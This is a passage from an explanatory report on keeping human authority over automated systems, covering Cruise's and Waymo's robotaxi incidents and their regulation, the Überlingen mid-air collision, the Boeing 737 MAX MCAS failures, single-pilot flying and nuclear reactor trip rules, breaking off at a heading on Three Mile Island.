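Cruise's behaviour afterwards damaged the company at least as much as the crash did. Its staff showed regulators a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and some viewers may have missed that part because of a poor internet connection. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA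 a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

Regulators depend on the company for most of what they know about a driverless crash, because there is no driver to interview and the company holds the recordings. If the company leaves out the worst part of the crash, regulators cannot exercise the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

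In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car braked before the collision and stopped almost immediately afterwards. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. After the collision, a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to move to the side of the road.

### A queue and a wrong answer

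A ratio of one assistant to 43 cars works only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes checks with a person first. The Spokesman-Review reported that the company described a "concentrated spike" in these requests and admitted that some cars had stayed still longer than usual. Residents shared pictures of cars blocking junctions.

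One car can safely stop on a quiet street to ask a remote assistant for help, but dozens stopping during a blackout can block other traffic, including ambulances. Hiring more assistants would help, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle most of the year. It is probably better to make the software rely less on assistants in situations that affect the whole fleet, and to test what it does when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that a truck that gets no answer should pull safely off the road.

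Waymo's software can reject a remote assistant's advice, but this did not prevent an error in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, records that the software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

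Markey's office says this casts doubt on the companies' claim that their software ignores dangerous advice. The claim is more plausible when the software has its own evidence of the danger. For example, it can reject a proposed path through a cyclist it has detected. But the software requested help with the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. A second assistant could check the answer, or the software could treat any possible school bus as active until it leaves. Both would cause delay, but the delay matters far less than the risk to a child.

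Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars over school buses a month earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars would stop for a bus, then drive on while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and gradually brought the rides back from late July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes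 the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The fixes did not work well enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold everyone back, usually so that workers can clear something from the road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because the police obviously did not want anyone to pass them.

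On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its taxis running on ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo will continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

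On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. The other covers junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer but then lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filings, says that the officer had signalled the car to stop. Once passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November.

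Remote assistance is weakest in cases like these. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not request help with it, and its assistants are not watching, so adding staff or speeding up the connection would not help. Having people monitor every Waymo car on a freeway would bring back the problem of keeping them alert through thousands of uneventful trips. Operating limits, which the DMV used, are a better tool here.

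Police at the scene also need a way to control the car. During a shooting in Austin in 2026, an officer had to move a Waymo himself. He took about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated system with the company's help, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes state rules from April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also tell companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

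### What Waymo's crash rates compare

Waymo defends itself mainly with its crash record. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports these figures alongside the freeway ban. The percentages compare Waymo's crashes per mile with its own estimate of how often people would crash under similar conditions, so they depend partly on how well the company matches those conditions.

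Outside checks are less complete. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it does not show whether Waymo is safer than a human driver. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the trucking publication Land Line, reports that Waymos were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November. That count is a poor measure of safety because it does not account for the miles each company drove and includes crashes that other drivers caused.

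Insurance claims offer another check, because they do not depend on what a company chooses to report as a crash. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with the insurer Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is only partly independent.

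Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of human driving would be expected to result in only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. The November construction-zone incidents and the school bus incident in Austin caused no collisions, so they would not raise the rate. The DMV and Waymo can therefore both be right, because a fleet may be safer than human drivers on average and still be an unacceptable danger to road workers.

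### The 2026 United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. There are two because countries approve cars in different ways. In the European Union, Britain and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and a UN Regulation sets out what the authority should check. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries that use this system have a Global Technical Regulation with largely the same content, and they decide how much of it to put into national law.

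UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules set no numerical threshold for this, such as a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes general requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer must use a safety case to show that its vehicle meets these requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

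Suppose a company wants approval for freeway taxis. It first defines the operating limits, including road types, weather and speeds. It then lists the hazards within those limits, such as road works. For each hazard, it makes a claim, for example that the car will not enter a closed lane, and supports it with evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. It must also show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on. Finally, it argues that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. An assessor can challenge any step, for instance by asking whether the tests included cones with gaps wide enough to drive through.

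Britain made this method a legal requirement for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The company, which knows the machine best, has to find the dangers and explain how it controls them, whereas a fixed test can only cover what the regulator thought of in advance. But a company can also start from the conclusion that its product is safe and collect evidence to match. Charles Haddon-Cave found this in his 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which had caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case was full of errors, and the people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety cases therefore depend on assessors who are able and willing to reject them.

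Other requirements in the regulations make it harder to treat the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with risks from the vehicle's design to the end of its life, and auditors must check this system periodically. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use those events to update its list of hazards. Under such rules, Waymo's construction-zone incidents in the spring would count as evidence against its safety case. Each vehicle must also record safety data in a form that investigators can retrieve, which would make an omission like Cruise's easier to expose.

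Some automated systems will still need someone in the vehicle who may have to take over, whom the UN rules call a "fallback user". According to drafting papers from spring 2026, summarised by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the vehicle must keep showing the user the information needed to take over, for instance through dashboard colours or lighting. One provision concerns whether the user is looking at the areas that matter for driving, such as the windscreen and mirrors. If the user does not take over, or if the vehicle has no fallback user, the system must reach a safe fallback by itself.

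The remote assistants who help today's robotaxis get much less attention. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version does not address. Its guidance mentions remote intervention as one way to follow a police officer's instructions, but sets no standard for how many cars an assistant may serve or how quickly the assistant must answer. A good safety case would have to cover both, but leaving this to each company is risky when none of the seven that Markey asked would say how often they use assistants.

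Countries will apply the regulations differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China said it was basing its own rules on the global draft but adding more detailed provisions. The American delegate praised the work, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. For now, American regulators oversee Waymo mainly through state permits and federal recalls.

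### Ten seconds to take over

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, is more prescriptive. Adopted in 2020, it covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it alerts the driver to take over and normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds, though a severe failure can shorten this period. If the driver does not respond, the system turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop.

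Ten seconds is much longer than the average first response that Zhang and colleagues found, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than 25. To cover such cases, the rule requires the car to stop itself if nobody responds. This works best in slow traffic, because at 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard.

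A fixed warning time is easy to test and gives every driver the same minimum. The new regulations rely more on the safety case, so a manufacturer could justify a longer or shorter warning for a particular road and system. This should produce better designs from careful companies, but it also gives careless companies more opportunity to defend poor ones.

### Who takes over the driver's duties

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver who must steer safely, obey the signs and answer for mistakes. When a car has no driver, someone else must take on these duties, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns most of them to companies. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. It must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets,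 since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. Some vehicles will also have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who could drive but is not driving. She cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light, but she must stay fit to drive. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible again when the time allowed runs out, and the car must deal safely with her failure to respond. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

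The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information from it, and senior managers can be personally liable. Cruise's conduct would closely fit an offence like this. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows driverless vehicles in operating areas approved by the authorities, but requires each vehicle to have a specific human as its "technical supervisor". She does not have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle, it must alert her in good time, propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it. The vehicle cannot carry out that manoeuvre until she approves it, so she is in the loop for the exceptional cases. She must also be able to switch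 the vehicle off, and must contact the passengers if it stops in its safe fallback.

As at Waymo, the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but German law, rather than company policy, sets the supervisor's duties. A 2022 ordinance also required supervisors to have a driving licence and technical qualifications, such as an engineering degree. An engineering degree seems excessive for deciding whether a car can go round a parked van, and requiring one would make a large fleet expensive to run. But a named supervisor with legal duties gives investigators someone to question. The law also requires the vehicle's owner to insure the supervisor against liability, so she is less likely to pay for a failure she could not have prevented.

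## Pilots and automation: the Überlingen collision and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots train for years to supervise automation and practise emergencies in simulators, so they should judge better than an ordinary driver when to trust a machine. Their judgement can still go wrong, and two sets of crashes show it doing so in opposite directions. Near Überlingen, in southern Germany, a crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction in 2002 when they should have followed their collision-avoidance system. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, the crews struggled against software that they could not override in time.

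### How collision-avoidance equipment coordinates two aircraft

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. If they fail, airliners have a last defence called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. From the replies it tracks each aircraft's distance, direction and height, and every second it recalculates how long remains until the closest approach. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators, describes what happens next at cruising height:

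1. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, the pilots of both aircraft hear "traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
2. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close, the two units coordinate by radio and choose opposite directions. One crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".
3. Each pilot switches off the autopilot and, within five seconds, starts to climb or descend, aiming for 1,500 feet a minute.
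4. If the aircraft are not separating fast enough, a unit can call for 2,500 feet a minute. In some cases, the units can reverse both directions.
5. When the danger has passed, the pilots hear "clear of conflict" and return to their assigned height.

The pilot is in the loop because the aircraft does not climb or descend until she moves the controls. But following her advisory may not prevent a collision if the other crew does the opposite of their own advisory.

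### The last two minutes at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet, in airspace that a controller in Zürich was managing alone.

The controller's colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had disconnected the main computer from the controller's screen, which removed the visual warning of conflicts. They had also switched off his direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport from a second desk, and he noticed the conflict too late. The times below are calculated from the BFU's clock times.

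| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | | | A controller in Karlsruhe sees an alert but cannot reach Zürich by phone |
| 62 | Copilot leaves his seat for the lavatory | | |
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Zürich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot begins to descend | |
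| 34 | Captain switches off the autopilot and descends | | |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the advisory to climb; instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | | | Controller repeats the instruction and places the 757 on the wrong side |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | | "Increase climb" | |
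| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. Simulations by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, showed that the first TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft.

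TCAS could have reversed its advisories after the Tupolev went the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals. The two aircraft never met the condition because they were approaching each other at almost the same height and descending at similar rates. Eurocontrol found that a software change developed before the accident would have given the 757's crew a reversal in time to avoid the collision.

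### Why the crew followed the controller

A controller had just ordered the Tupolev to descend, and its pilot had started to do so when TCAS advised a climb, so obeying the advisory meant reversing the descent. The crew's flight manual did not settle which instruction to follow. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, while another described looking out and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision.

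The international rules were little better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, but it put the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an advisory to climb.

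The two crews' training also differed. The 757's captain had practised responding to TCAS advisories in a simulator less than a week before the collision. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but it did not include simulator practice.

### Giving the equipment priority

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller told them. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' reference site Code7700, notes that ICAO has since rewritten its rules to give the advisory priority over the controller's instructions. A pilot may now refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

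TCAS advice takes priority for good reasons. A pilot at night can see another aircraft's lights but has trouble judging its height and path. The Zürich controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he received no automatic notice of the TCAS instruction for the 757 to descend. The TCAS units had more recent data and had coordinated their advice. TCAS also intervenes only after ordinary separation has failed, so letting the controller overrule it then makes little sense.

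The rule leaves the pilot much less discretion, but she can still refuse, for example, to descend into a mountain or to climb so steeply that the aircraft stalls. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the advisory automatically, and the pilot can take over. That seems a sensible next step, since the rules already expect pilots to comply within seconds.

Responsibility for the collision also reached further up the organization than it did in Tempe. Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. A man whose wife and two children died on the Tupolev had killed the controller in 2004.

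### How MCAS kept pushing the nose down

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was very high, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The stabilizer sets the aircraft's balance. The pilot makes quicker changes by pushing or pulling the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel behind the stabilizer.

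The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, explains the failure in its summary of the aircraft's return to service (FAA (2020) is the fullest technical account). It unfolded as follows:

1. A small vane on the side of the nose, which measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, gave a false high reading. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one.
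2. The software responded as it would to a dangerously high nose, and tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down.
3. The pilot countered it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which tilt the stabilizer back.
4. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset. Five seconds later, because the false reading continued, it tilted the stabilizer again by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved.
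5. The cycle repeated. If the pilot's corrections were too small to undo each movement, the stabilizer moved further out of balance until pulling the column could no longer hold the nose up.

The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut off electric power to the stabilizer. A different Lion Air crew had used them the day before the first crash, when the same aircraft developed the same fault, and had landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which they could not do at the aircraft's high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

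After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. For four months, protection against a known design fault therefore depended mainly on crews responding quickly and correctly.

### The four-second assumption

Regulators judge an aircraft's systems partly by how bad a failure would be. A "major" failure reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work, and under FAA guidance it should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would prevent safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault.

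An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM traces how the FAA came to define "extremely improbable" numerically for computerised flight controls. The agency first proposed that the controls should be as reliable as the wings, meaning they should never fail, but engineers could not design to that standard. In a 1974 memo, the FAA accepted a predicted rate of one failure per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 330 years to fly a billion hours.

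The article compares this with American roads, where it calculates about one death for every two million hours of driving. It argues that the target for driverless cars should be much stricter than that rate. The comparison is rough because it sets one type of aircraft failure against all fatal car crashes. But aviation at least gives designers a numerical target, unlike the new United Nations rules for automated cars.

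Engineers can't test a system for a billion hours, so they have to predict its failure rate, and their prediction may depend on what they assume people will do. Boeing determined that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. This helped put the failure in the "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

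Boeing had evidence against that assumption. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". In an email that November, an employee wrote that "the reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020). Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports but told neither the FAA nor its customers, according to CBS News. The rules did not require Boeing to tell them. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let it operate in more flight conditions without repeating its safety assessments.

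The one slow response showed that a trained pilot could take much longer than four seconds, though not how long most pilots would take. That should have been enough to question a design that was safe only if pilots responded quickly. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

The crews also faced a harder task than the one Boeing had tested. A false sensor reading set off several alarms at once, including a stall warning and alerts that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's simulator tests of pilot response did not include these other alarms. Unlike Vasquez, these pilots were attentive, but they had too many warnings, and none of them named MCAS.

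Most pilots had no way to work out the cause, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Every MAX should also have alerted pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Business Jet Traveler reports that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and that Boeing failed to disclose this.

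### What had to change before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to return in November 2020. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the design changes mandatory. The main requirements were these:

| Change | What it restored to the pilot |
|---|---|
| MCAS uses both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Control of the aircraft's balance when one sensor fails |
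| MCAS acts only once each time the nose is too high, and the trim switches no longer reset it | A correction that lasts |
| The software limits how far MCAS can tilt the stabilizer | Enough elevator movement to control the nose with the column alone |
| A new monitor compares the flight computers and shuts down wrong stabilizer commands | Time, because safety no longer depends on a quick reaction |
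| The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Warning that a reading may be false |
| Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must complete special training | The knowledge to recognise a fault and respond |
| Repairers make a final independent check of each sensor, and airlines test both sensors before an aircraft returns to service | Readings worth relying on |

The most important change was that the FAA now required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure without relying on the crew to carry out an emergency procedure quickly. New training and checklists still help, but they are no longer the main defence.

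*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that six features of the first design broke existing rules. If so, the problem lay more in how Boeing and the FAA applied the rules than in the rules themselves. The single-sensor design supports that view, because the billion-hour target would have been strict enough if Boeing had correctly classified the failure as catastrophic.

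American rules also protect the pilot's power to overrule an autopilot. Each control wheel must have a button that quickly disconnects the autopilot. If a pilot instead pushes or pulls against the controls while the autopilot is on, the autopilot must not create a hazard. But MCAS operated in manual flight, so disconnecting the autopilot did not stop it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing had MCAS bypass this protection because the system was supposed to work when a pilot was pulling the nose too high.

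The MAX crashes therefore don't justify letting pilots ignore TCAS. At Überlingen, the coordinated TCAS units on the two aircraft had better information than anyone in the cockpits or control room. In the MAX, MCAS acted on one faulty sensor while a second sensor gave a different reading. Whether pilots or automation should have priority depends on how good each one's information is and what happens if it is wrong, and designers have to settle both questions before an emergency.

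### The dispute over flying with one pilot

The Tupolev had five people in its cockpit. Newer airliners need only two because automation has replaced the navigator and the flight engineer. Some manufacturers and airlines would like to reduce the crew further, and in 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began a project to study two ways of doing so. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole trip.

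EASA's reasons for the study are the potential for better safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. The savings are easiest to see on long flights, which often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could manage the cruise alone, some of those flights would need only two pilots. Supporters can also point out that the cruise is usually the least busy part of a flight and automation already does most of the flying.

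A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reported the study's findings in June 2025. The study found that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This applied even if a pilot flew alone only during the cruise. The unresolved risks included a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and having no colleague to check for mistakes, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

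The finding means that supporters of single-pilot flying have not shown it to be as safe as flying with two pilots, though this does not prove that single-pilot flying is more dangerous. It is reasonable to require evidence that it is as safe before removing a pilot. Uber instead put one operator in each test car and found out about the risks afterwards.

Überlingen gives some support to each side. The 757's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came, and he responded correctly within about two seconds. On the Tupolev, a correct second opinion was available, but it did not help because the crew did not act on it. Pilot illness is a harder objection for supporters of single-pilot flying to answer. In February 2024, the copilot of a Lufthansa Airbus lost consciousness while the captain was in the lavatory, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no pilot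 flying it. The captain got back into the cockpit and landed safely, but a single-pilot flight would have had no other pilot to take over.

Pilots' unions opposed the proposals and welcomed the result. Because the unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, the independent study deserves more weight than either group's position. EASA will reconsider letting one pilot fly alone in the cruise only after manufacturers develop and test a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The cockpit would have to manage the pilot's workload, monitor her health, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup.

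The backup would be hard to design safely. To help an unconscious pilot, it would need the power to take control without her agreement. But if a health sensor wrongly showed that she had collapsed, she would need to be able to overrule the backup at once. Boeing failed to solve this problem with MCAS, and the usual solution, a pilot override, works only if the pilot is awake.

AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported after the pause that Airbus was likely to continue its research. As of 2026, large airliners in Europe still fly with two pilots.

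## Nuclear reactors, factory robots and stock exchanges: acting faster than people can

TCAS gives a pilot about half a minute to avoid a collision, but some machines leave much less time. A robot arm can injure a worker before he sees it move, and a faulty trading program can make thousands of trades while its owner reads the first error message. Nobody can approve each action at that speed, and a person who is only watching will often react too late. People can keep authority over such machines by deciding beforehand what should trigger a stop, letting automatic equipment carry it out, and deciding afterwards when the machine may start again.

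### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, which control rods can stop by absorbing neutrons. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the fuel. Separate sets of instruments measure pressure, temperature and power. If enough of them cross a limit, typically two out of four, breakers cut the current to the magnets and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. Engineers call this a trip. A power failure also releases the rods, which shuts the reactor down. One broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one, a protection that MCAS lacked because it relied on a single sensor.

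A trip stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel still gives off about 6% of the reactor's full heat just afterwards, and more than 1% an hour later. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. Other safety systems therefore start automatically to keep water flowing, and designers must decide how long those systems should be able to run without human help.

### The 30-minute rule

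Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the automatic systems to be able to work without operators for about 30 minutes. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says a plant's safety case should not rely on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system during that time. The rule limits what designers may assume, but operators may still act sooner.

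Suppose a pipe breaks and an emergency tank starts supplying water. An alarm alerts the operators one minute later. Analysts estimate that the operators will need 12 minutes to work out what happened and five more to connect a second tank, so they would probably finish 18 minutes after the break. Under the rule, the designer must assume that they start connecting it only at minute 31 and finish at minute 36. The first tank must therefore last more than 36 minutes. A tank that lasts 25 minutes would be too small, even though the operators would probably connect the second one before it ran out.

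ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle based on a judgement about when people make mistakes. The risk of error is highest just after something goes wrong, when operators are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation, and it falls as they get more time to think. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need, which would differ for every fault and plant.

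Operators can start a safety system early if they see the need, or restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a system while instruments still show it is needed, because adding protection by mistake usually does less harm than removing it by mistake.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also use the 30-minute figure, while the American standard ANS-58.8 sets criteria for working out minimum response times. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, designers also use those criteria to decide which actions must be automatic.

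| Standard | When the design may start to rely on people | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| British principles | About 30 minutes after the plant alerts the operators | Cover other nuclear facilities as well as reactors |
| WENRA reference levels | 30 minutes after the fault begins | Allow earlier action if the plant justifies it, writes procedures and practises them in a simulator |
| IAEA guide SSG-2 | For example, 30 minutes in the control room or 60 elsewhere in the plant | Requires a justification for each reactor design |
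| American ANS-58.8 | After a minimum time worked out from its criteria | Covers light-water reactors after an automatic trip |

America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected such criteria to make plants automate some of the operators' tasks, which would reduce mistakes and so the risk of core damage. But in 1997 the NRC described several plants whose safety analyses had begun to rely on operators instead of automatic equipment.

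ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already paying attention, can recognise the few possible faults and responds to all of them by stopping the crane. A reactor operator may have to choose between several responses, some of which would make things worse.

### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

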